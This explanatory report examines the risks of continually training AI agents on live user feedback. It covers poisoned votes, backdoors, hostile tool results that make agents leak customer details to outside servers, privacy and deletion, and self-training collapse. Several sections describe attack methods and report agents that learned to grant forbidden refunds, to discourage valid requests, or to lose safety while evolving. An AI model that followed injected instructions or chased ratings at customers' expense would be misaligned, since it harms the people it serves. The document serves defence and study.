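High ratings for harmful answers do not necessarily make a trained model more harmful. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit problematic answers and had the reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. Giving it more answers to choose from barely changed the share of harmful ones it chose. A broader reward can thus avoid amplifying users' preference for harmful answers, although this one did not correct that preference.

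Customer service involves fewer personal decisions than the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found most problems, but a customer who believes a false claim that the return period is over may still thank the agent and leave. The shop could catch false claims like this by checking them against its returns policy, and false confirmations by checking them against payment records. These checks don't depend on the customer's approval, but they would miss an agent that discourages a valid refund request without saying anything false, as the simulated booking agent did when it talked users out of their trips.

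## Poisoned feedback and private data

Some users exploit training on purpose. A company can vet the people it pays to write training examples, but an agent that trains on live traffic learns from anyone who can use it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a travel-booking agent that learns from ratings. An attacker uses automated accounts to give five stars whenever the agent picks a fraudulent seller and one star whenever it picks an honest one, until the agent learns to prefer fraudulent sellers.

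Training on live interactions also puts honest users' privacy at risk, because the model can memorize what they type and what the agent reads on their behalf, then reproduce it in a stranger's conversation.

### What one user's votes changed

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a single user could change a model using only prompts and votes. The user can't write the model's answers, but can ask questions that sometimes produce a bad answer and then vote for it.

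The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 feedback examples, 200 of them from the attacker. Most used KTO, a training method that makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. KTO needs only one answer per prompt, so it suits live traffic.

The model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time before training and up to 65% of the time afterwards. For false financial headlines, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It usually gave its original answers, and only 16% of its answers contained the false claims even when half of the 10,000 examples came from the attacker.

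Insecure code was easier to teach. After training, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing behavior than to add a fact that contradicts its knowledge. If so, a fraudster could more easily teach the kettle agent to skip the order lookup than teach it a made-up returns policy. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company's ordinary tests might not reveal the attack.

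Hillel and colleagues assume that the company trains directly on users' votes without filtering out the attacker's, and they could not test the safeguards of commercial services. The effect was also weaker with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. For DPO, they report figures of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

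### From thousands of votes to millions

Hillel and colleagues argue that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time. They reason that the attacker's examples all push the model in one direction, while other users' feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them.

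Whether this holds for a large service depends partly on how it trains. In one pass through the data, the attacker's total push on the weights is roughly

$$\frac{\eta\,n_p\,\bar g}{B}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $n_p$ the number of poisoned examples, $\bar g$ their average gradient and $B$ the batch size. If the batch size stays the same, more honest data means more batches but does not reduce the push. If the company instead puts all the data into one large batch, as live training tends to do, the push shrinks. At Fin's volume, a five-hour batch would hold about 60,000 conversations, and 100 poisoned ones would make up 0.17% of it. A company that raises its learning rate to suit the larger batch would lose some of this protection.

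*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned a very small share of a model's initial training text to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, the backdoor survived all later training. In the single run at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the cue triggered the behaviour on only 1.4% of prompts. The number of poisoned documents fell along with their share, so these results don't show which of the two matters more.

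A large service is probably safest on subjects that many people ask about, because honest votes there oppose the attacker's. On an obscure subject, such as one small shop's reputation, the attacker may cast most of the votes.

### Hostile text in tool results

An attacker can poison the training data without an account if the agent reads web pages or tool results that the attacker can edit. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the shop tasks in *τ-bench*. A strong model collected 4,000 training examples while a compromised tool returned instructions to send customers' details to an outside server. The model followed them in 200 examples, and the researchers then trained a smaller model on all 4,000.

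After training, the smaller model obeyed the same hostile text every time, up from 17% before. Its success rate on the shop tasks also rose from 22.6% to 43.8%, so a company that looked only at task success would have seen a large improvement.

Rewards based on results may not correct this. If the kettle agent issues the right refund but also leaks the customer's address, the customer may still thank it, and training will then reinforce both actions. When Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned model further with GRPO, rewarding it only for completed tasks, its success rate rose by about ten percentage points, but it still leaked data on 99.6% of tasks that contained the cue.

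Further training worked better for Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted a cue that made models comply with harmful requests, and later training on clean preference data reduced compliance almost to zero. The results probably differed because their clean data favoured harmless answers, whereas a reward for completed tasks doesn't penalize a leak.

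But Sanderson and colleagues also found that two weak attacks can reinforce each other. When they poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples in the first stage of training and 1% of the preference pairs in the second, the combined attack succeeded nearly every time. A company that checks each dataset separately could judge both harmless.

### How well the defences work

The simplest defence is to limit how much feedback one account can contribute. If an attack takes 100 votes and each account can cast five, the attacker needs 20 accounts. A shop can make those accounts expensive by counting feedback only from customers who have paid for an order.

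A company can also look for users whose feedback is unreliable. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a small model to recognize abusive messages from labels that users supplied. In most tests, half of the users were malicious. One defence removed labels that disagreed with the predictions of models trained on the rest of the data. Another also removed everything from users who disagreed too often. The table shows the trained model's error rate:

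| Malicious users' behaviour | No defence | Remove suspicious labels | Also remove suspicious users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious users | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Mislabel 80% of their messages | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Send only subtly abusive messages and label them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

Judging users by their whole record helped against the attackers in the second row, but both defences made things worse against those in the third. These attackers' labels all agreed with one another, so the models used for checking probably learned the same false pattern. In this case, 71% of the labels the first defence removed were honest. Coordinated votes for a single false claim could cause the same problem.

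Filters that scan the text have had mixed results. Boisvert and colleagues ran four safety models over their poisoned examples. On web-browsing data, the best one caught 69.3% of them without flagging any harmless ones. On the shop data, the model that caught the most poisoned examples found 20.8% of them and also flagged half of the harmless ones, because customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers. It would have left 158 poisoned examples in the data. In a related test on the same tasks, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, but 100 were enough for the attack to succeed 97% of the time.

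Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to identify the attacker. They assume that someone has swapped the labels on at most $K$ preference pairs, and remove the $K$ pairs whose swapping would change training most. In their simplified model, that change is

$$s=\beta\,\lVert\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\rVert$$

where $\psi$ describes each answer as a list of numbers, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is a training setting. Suppose $K$ is 100 out of 1,000 pairs, the 100 largest values average 1.5 and the next largest is 1. Removing those pairs reduces the most that the attacker can shift the average gradient from 0.15 to about 0.11. But it also discards honest data, which by Yang and colleagues' formula could shift the gradient by up to 0.25. The actual shift may be much smaller,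 but the guarantee alone doesn't show that the defence is worth its cost. Live traffic also rarely provides two answers to the same prompt.

A company can also wait before training on feedback, which gives it time to notice, for example, that hundreds of similar accounts appeared on one day. But with a new model version every five hours, a week's delay makes the data more than thirty versions old. Published measurements of how much such delays help are hard to find. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that less work had gone into defending against poisoning than against hostile instructions in an agent's input. It also found that no single type of defence was strong in every respect.

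Both the training data and the agent still need separate review. A shop could have an employee approve any training data that would change how the agent handles money. It could also test each new version of the agent on sensitive tasks, with and without hostile text in the tool results, and check both whether the agent completed the task and what it sent to outside servers.

### What agents' logs contain

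A training log contains everything the model received, and an agent receives much more than a chatbot does. A coding agent reads source code and configuration files, which may include passwords. An office assistant reads emails from people who never agreed to have them used for training. ThePrint reports that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy treats data from connected services as part of a user's inputs and Claude's actions as part of its outputs.

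Automatic redaction removes only some private data, because a program can recognize an access key by its format more easily than it can recognize a trade secret. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, when a Claude Code user agrees to share a session transcript after a satisfaction survey, the software removes known patterns of access keys but uploads source code and file contents unchanged. Anthropic doesn't train on these transcripts, but a company that did would have the same difficulty removing private data.

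Models can memorize such details and repeat them. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that models memorized personal details that appeared only in their inputs. Using a loss mask to train only on the agent's own words may therefore not fully protect what the customer wrote. The agent's words can also contain private data, for instance when the agent repeats an address to confirm it.

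Differential privacy is the most formal protection. It adds noise during training so that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of about $e^{\varepsilon}$. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) describes tests with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, 1 and 10, which correspond to factors of about 1.1, 2.7 and 22,000. These limits applied to single code snippets. For a programmer who contributed 100 snippets, even an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 allows a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a company would have to set the limit per user, which would also restrict what a malicious user could teach the model.

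In the memorization study, the noise added by differential privacy sometimes reduced leaks more than other methods did, but the results were unstable and the models often became less useful. *TRAP* (2026) rates each defence by its worst result on four memorization tests, so a method can't look safe by passing only one of them.

### Why deletion is difficult after training

A company can delete a conversation from its logs, but it can't delete it from the model's weights in the same way, because each training update changes many of the same numbers as other updates. To remove the conversation's influence exactly, the company would have to return to a version saved before the conversation and repeat all later training without it.

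If a company trains on a fixed dataset, it can remove a deleted conversation's influence by retraining without it, though this is expensive. With live traffic, retraining on the remaining logs would remove the conversation but not its influence on the data that followed. Later customers were responding to an agent that had already learned from the deleted conversation, and the company can't rerun their conversations.

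Written instructions are easier to correct. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that learns by editing a text file of skills while its weights stay fixed. Poisoned reference answers led the agent to add a harmful rule to the file, and the rule took effect on all 200 test questions that contained its trigger cue. Deleting the rule stopped the effect in the run they checked. In spreadsheet tasks, the same attack failed on all 120 tests, mainly because the software that summarized the lessons left out the exact details.

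### What three providers' terms allow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all train on some of their users' data. The main rules are in Anthropic's *Data usage*, OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*:

| Company | Individual users | Business customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains on chats and coding sessions when the user's setting allows it | Doesn't train on Claude Code data unless the customer opts in |
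| OpenAI | Trains by default; users can opt out | Doesn't train by default |
| Cursor | May train on code, prompts and editor actions unless Privacy Mode is on | The same Privacy Mode rule, plus separate data agreements |

Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the rule introduced that autumn as a change from opt-in to opt-out consent. According to ConductAtlas' *No sale of personal data targeted advertising opt out*, an analysis of the January 2026 policy, Anthropic could still train on conversations that it flagged for safety review or that users submitted as feedback, so a user who opts out and later rates an answer may still contribute that conversation.

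Opting out or deleting a conversation mostly affects future training. OpenAI's opt-out covers new conversations. If a user deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic won't use it for future training, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*. Neither action removes what an existing model has learned.

In Europe, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists fulfilling a contract with the user and the company's "legitimate interests" among its usual grounds. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests and, under certain conditions, demand that a company erase their data. Deleting the data from logs is straightforward, but removing it from a trained model's weights is much harder.

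The kettle's buyer has no account with the company that supplies the shop's model, so they have no setting to change. The shop makes that choice for its customers and is therefore responsible for telling them about it.

### Who is missing from the data

Users who opt out of training differ from those who don't. Suppose 2,000 of an agent's 10,000 users handle confidential work, and 80% of them opt out, compared with 20% of everyone else. The training data then covers 400 users with confidential work and 6,400 others. Users with confidential work make up 20% of all users but only about 6% of those in the data, so the agent will mostly learn what suits the others.

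The company can correct the proportions by giving each remaining user in the first group a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 1.25. This weighting reduces the effective sample size from 6,800 users to 5,000. It also assumes that the 400 who stayed resemble the 1,600 who left, although the 400 may have stayed because their work was less sensitive. If a company excludes all business customers by default, weighting cannot correct for their absence because the data contains none of them.

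Poisoning also becomes easier when honest users opt out of data sharing, because attackers stay opted in. If 3,200 of 10,000 honest users opt out, each malicious vote carries almost 50% more weight relative to the honest votes.

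## Gains and decline over many rounds of updates

An agent that trains on live traffic helps produce its own future training data. The model writes replies on Monday, the company trains it on some of them, and the updated model writes Tuesday's replies. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop. A small error in choosing the training data can therefore grow from one round to the next.

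### How small errors and preferences compound

Suppose the shop trains its agent to copy the conversations that a judge model accepts. The judge never changes, and it accepts 40% of successful conversations and 5% of failed ones. The share of failures in the training data then depends on how good the agent already is:

| Agent's success rate | Successes accepted per 100 tickets | Failures accepted per 100 tickets | Failures in the training data |
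|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 5% | 2 | 4.75 | 70% |

The judge's errors hardly matter while the agent does well. But if the success rate drops, the agent copies more failures, which can lower it further.

Users' preferences can compound too. Suppose customers see two replies and, when only one is chatty, pick it 60% of the time, and the shop trains the next version on the replies they pick. If half of the replies are chatty at first, 55% are chatty after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty.

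Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe each round as

$$q_{t+1}(x)=f\,q_{\text{fixed}}(x)+(1-f)\,H_t(x)\,q_t(x)$$

where $q_t(x)$ is the share of output $x$ in round $t$, and $H_t(x)$ measures how much users' choices increase or reduce that share. A fraction $f$ of the training data comes from a fixed source, $q_{\text{fixed}}$. If 10% of the shop's data came from a fixed set with equal numbers of chatty and brief replies, the chatty share would settle at about 79%. With 50% fixed data, it would settle at about 55%.

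In their model, users' preferences also drift towards whatever the model produces. Without fixed data, any output with a large enough early lead eventually replaces all the others. With enough fixed data, the system always settles into the same mix of outputs. However, when users' choices are moderately consistent ($\tau=1$ in the paper), the proof guarantees this only if more than 99% of the data is fixed. By contrast, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues that a relatively small amount of real data can stabilize repeated language-model training.

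### A year of nightly updates

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested such a loop over unusually long periods, in 127 runs lasting up to a year. The study used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The agent attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained a small adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted, together with recent examples from earlier days.

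Most runs used WebShop, a simulated shop in which the agent searches for a product and buys it. A regular exam of 50 separate tasks measured progress on a scale from 0 to 100. The first experiment compared four judges and a model that never trained, usually with five runs each:

| Who chose the training examples | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's true score | 63.2 |
| A rule that read the user's verdict without error | 41.6 |
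| The agent, without the user's words | 27.0 |
| The agent, with the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

The agents that judged themselves improved quickly at first. By day 7 they averaged 55 if they did not read the user's words and 45 if they did, but all nine completed runs then declined. In a separate year-long test, five agents that also read the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6. By day 14 they had fallen back to their starting score of 15, and their final average was 5. An agent trained on true scores scored 61 after a year. Three other adapter designs, including one that froze older adapters to protect what they had learned, did not prevent the decline.

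The agent learned the simple skill of completing a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on true scores, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Agents that collapsed had mostly stopped buying anything.

### When politeness counts as success

Kongsilp then built a separate judge that read only the user's request and reaction. Its weights stayed fixed, so the agent's training could not alter it. The first version worked fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly. The next experiment used a second version of the judge and more realistic users, who sometimes gave up politely. Three of the five runs in that experiment collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after one night.

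In each of those runs, the judge had accepted between one and three failed attempts. One user asked for loafers, received nothing and wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The judge gave this attempt the highest possible score. With so few examples on the first night, one such mistake could make up most of the training data. The agents then bought less, so more users gave up politely. In total, between 96% and 100% of the examples these three agents learned from were failed attempts.

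The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by agents trained on true scores. The fifth run collapsed after training on a single give-up on the first night.

The four successful runs then faded to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. The stricter judge accepted about two examples a day, compared with 20 under the true score. Kongsilp doesn't know why the runs faded. Repetition could be one cause, because at two examples a day, each example stays among the recent ones for about three weeks instead of about two days.

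### Why customers thanked the agent for failures

Kongsilp also tested the third judge on *τ²-bench*, the successor to *τ-bench*. The simulated customers in *τ²-bench* see the conversation but not the database that records whether the agent completed the task, so they sincerely thanked the agent even after it had used the wrong payment method, broken a rule or missed a detail. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but about 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures.

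Results from before training help explain this figure. On airline tasks, the judge accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures. The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved a quarter of these tasks, so 100 conversations would yield 1.5 accepted successes and 22.5 accepted failures. The judge probably accepted so few successes because the correct response on some airline tasks is to refuse, and customers are happier when the agent grants a forbidden cancellation than when it explains the rules.

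After 30 days of training on these reactions, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. When the model learned only from true successes, the rate still fell, to 13%. About three quarters of those successes were airline tasks. The model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar "Matthew effect", in which models generate more and more training data for easy tasks and little for hard ones.

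### How strong the evidence is

Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because an agent that has collapsed can only supply failures. The correlation was −0.61 without the runs trained on true scores, and weak among self-judging agents alone.

The first night gives better evidence, because all agents started at about the same level. Among the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had accepted no training examples.

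Agents with fallible judges also got a second try at tasks judged unsuccessful, and they trained on pairs of better and worse attempts. Agents trained on true scores did neither, so the judge may not explain the whole difference between the two groups. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the WebShop users. The third judge's instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers message, which partly explains its improvement on such messages.

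Larger models might judge their own work better, but their performance can also decline. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on programming problems rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That experiment used a different training method and did not involve users.

### Planning skills that kept improving

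Corrêa and colleagues trained a model over five generations, each time only on plans that the checking program had accepted. By the fifth generation, the model solved 154 of 1,000 Blocksworld puzzles, up from 52. On Rovers, which involves planning for robots on Mars, it rose from 41 to 206, and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 33 to 97. It also learned to write longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35.

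Without the filter, the Blocksworld result levelled off at about 80, even though the fifth generation had 4,017 training examples instead of 356. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found that over ten generations of unfiltered self-training, models first got better and then worse at combining familiar parts of language into new meanings. Filtering by task success sustained the improvement, but random filtering did not.

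The experiments by Kongsilp and by Corrêa and colleagues differed mainly in what did the filtering:

| Filter | Task and duration | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks plans | Blocksworld, five generations | 52 of 1,000 | 154 of 1,000 |
| True score | WebShop, one year | 15 | 61 |
| Agent, with the user's words | WebShop, one year | 15 | 5 |
| Third judge of reactions | WebShop, 60 days | 13 | 15 |
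| Third judge of reactions | *τ²-bench*, 30 days | 23% | 4% |

Corrêa and colleagues also prevented errors from accumulating in the weights by training each generation from the original model, using the shortest valid plan found so far for each puzzle. A bad generation therefore could not add wrong plans to the training data or pass its weights on to the next generation. They saw no sign of collapse in tests of up to ten generations, though improvement slowed after the fifth.

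A shop could copy this design by keeping its verified tickets and periodically retraining from the original model. But the puzzles stayed the same and involved no users, and a program could check every answer. Corrêa and colleagues warn that when users do the filtering, their choices act as a hidden reward that may conflict with a model's safety training.

### Safety declines in weights and in memory

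Agents can become less safe while they get better at their work. *SEABench* (2026) counted 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by agents that had changed through experience, compared with 833 for unchanged agents. These figures combine several setups, but other experiments separate changes to a model's weights from changes to its memory, the text that the software saves from earlier tasks and adds to later prompts.

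#### Changes to the weights

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked three models through 500 steps of self-training. Their refusal rates for harmful requests fell from between 96% and 99% to about 70% to 75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) saw a similar gradual decline in models that wrote their own programming exercises and learned to solve them, although the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

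Ordinary training data can have the same effect. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, 2026) trained models on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another. One model initially complied with about 2% of harmful requests, but its compliance rate averaged 36.7% over the four stages.

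#### Changes to the memory

Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent that had fixed weights but saved strategies from earlier tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another test, a simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund and began to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

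Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that memories of harmless tasks are enough to make an agent less safe. With such memories, GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful web-browsing requests, up from 37% without them. With equally long instructions instead of memories, it carried out 38%, so longer prompts were not the cause. The memories mostly described how to complete tasks and rarely when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals made the agent safer, but it then completed fewer harmless tasks.

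In Shao and colleagues' tests with hand-written memories, models often chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the customer or the business. Without the memories, they never did. Telling the models to treat memories only as references reduced the rate of these choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. A shop could also delete the memory of an unreasonable refund.

### How the agent changes its users

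A company can also misread its progress because the agent affects which users stay. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes loops in which a model's decisions shrink some groups' share of later training data, sometimes until those groups disappear from it.

Suppose the agent solves 90% of simple tickets and 40% of complicated ones. At first, 800 customers have simple problems and 200 have complicated ones. Each month, 2% of the first group and 20% of the second stop using the agent:

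| | Customers with simple problems | Customers with complicated problems | Tickets solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| After six months | 709 | 52 | 87% |

This assumes that every customer sends the same number of tickets. The success rate rises by seven percentage points even though the agent hasn't improved. Meanwhile, the training data includes fewer examples of the tickets that are most needed for training.

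The customers who stay may also change what they ask. If the agent handles refunds well but exchanges badly, they may request a refund and order the product again. Someone reading the log could then conclude that customers rarely want exchanges. The agent can also influence opinions. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that people who write with a biased AI assistant shift their own views in the same direction.

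To separate these effects, the shop could keep using an old version of the agent for a small, randomly chosen group of customers. If that version's success rate also rises, the tickets have probably become easier. Contacting customers who left would show what they had stopped asking for.

### Replay, frozen judges and regression tests

#### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into new training data so that the model doesn't forget earlier skills. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a tiny model learned four operations on short numbers, such as addition and sorting, one after another. Replaying examples the model had generated itself eliminated forgetting. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replay in a large model, using both original training data and new responses from the unmodified model. Replaying generated responses would also let a shop avoid storing customers' conversations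 for years.

Replaying old examples preserves mistakes as well as skills. Kongsilp's agents replayed only recent examples, so those whose performance had collapsed kept training on failures. The shop would need to replay verified tickets and include enough of each type. Kongsilp suggests balancing examples across skills but didn't test this.

Training on the model's own current outputs, called on-policy data, may also reduce forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning damaged earlier skills less than supervised fine-tuning did, and traced the difference to on-policy data. But Kongsilp's agents also learned mainly from their own recent attempts, so fresh data are not enough to prevent decline if the judge accepts failures.

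Choosing training examples that change the model less can also help. Bach and colleagues left out the examples that would have changed the model most and trained on those with a moderate effect. This reduced average compliance with harmful requests from 36.7% to 10.2% in the model described above. In another model, the largest loss of an earlier skill in one stage fell from 32.5 to 5.6 percentage points. The method required 51% more computation. Penalizing the first model for departing from its original behaviour reduced compliance only to 33.5%. Such a penalty protects behaviour only on the prompts where the trainer applies it, so those prompts may need to include harmful requests.

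#### Frozen judges

A frozen judge can't become more lenient as the agent changes. Kongsilp's first judge was 82.6% accurate on the first day and 82.8% accurate two weeks later. But freezing also preserves the judge's errors, as the second version's response to polite customers showed. New kinds of tasks can cause more errors. When Kongsilp left one type of task out of the second version's training, the judge accepted between 0.5% and 8.1% of negative reactions to that type.

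#### Regression tests

A regression test checks whether a new version has lost skills that earlier versions had. Kongsilp's exams measured the decline, but the software did not use them to reject updates. If the software had kept the best version so far, the self-judging agents that averaged 55 on day 7 would not have fallen to 27. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites evidence that stopping early recovers part of the lost accuracy on programming tasks.

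The four agents whose scores fell between days 14 and 60 lost less than one point a day on average, so only a comparison with a much older version would have shown the decline clearly. If the shop compares new versions with the best earlier one, it should use separate tasks for the final check, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck.

The tests should also cover refusals and tasks that rarely appear in the training data. The model that lost most of its telecom skill would have appeared to improve if tested only on airline tasks. If the agent has a memory, the shop should test it with the memory attached, because a single new entry can change its behaviour even when the weights stay the same.
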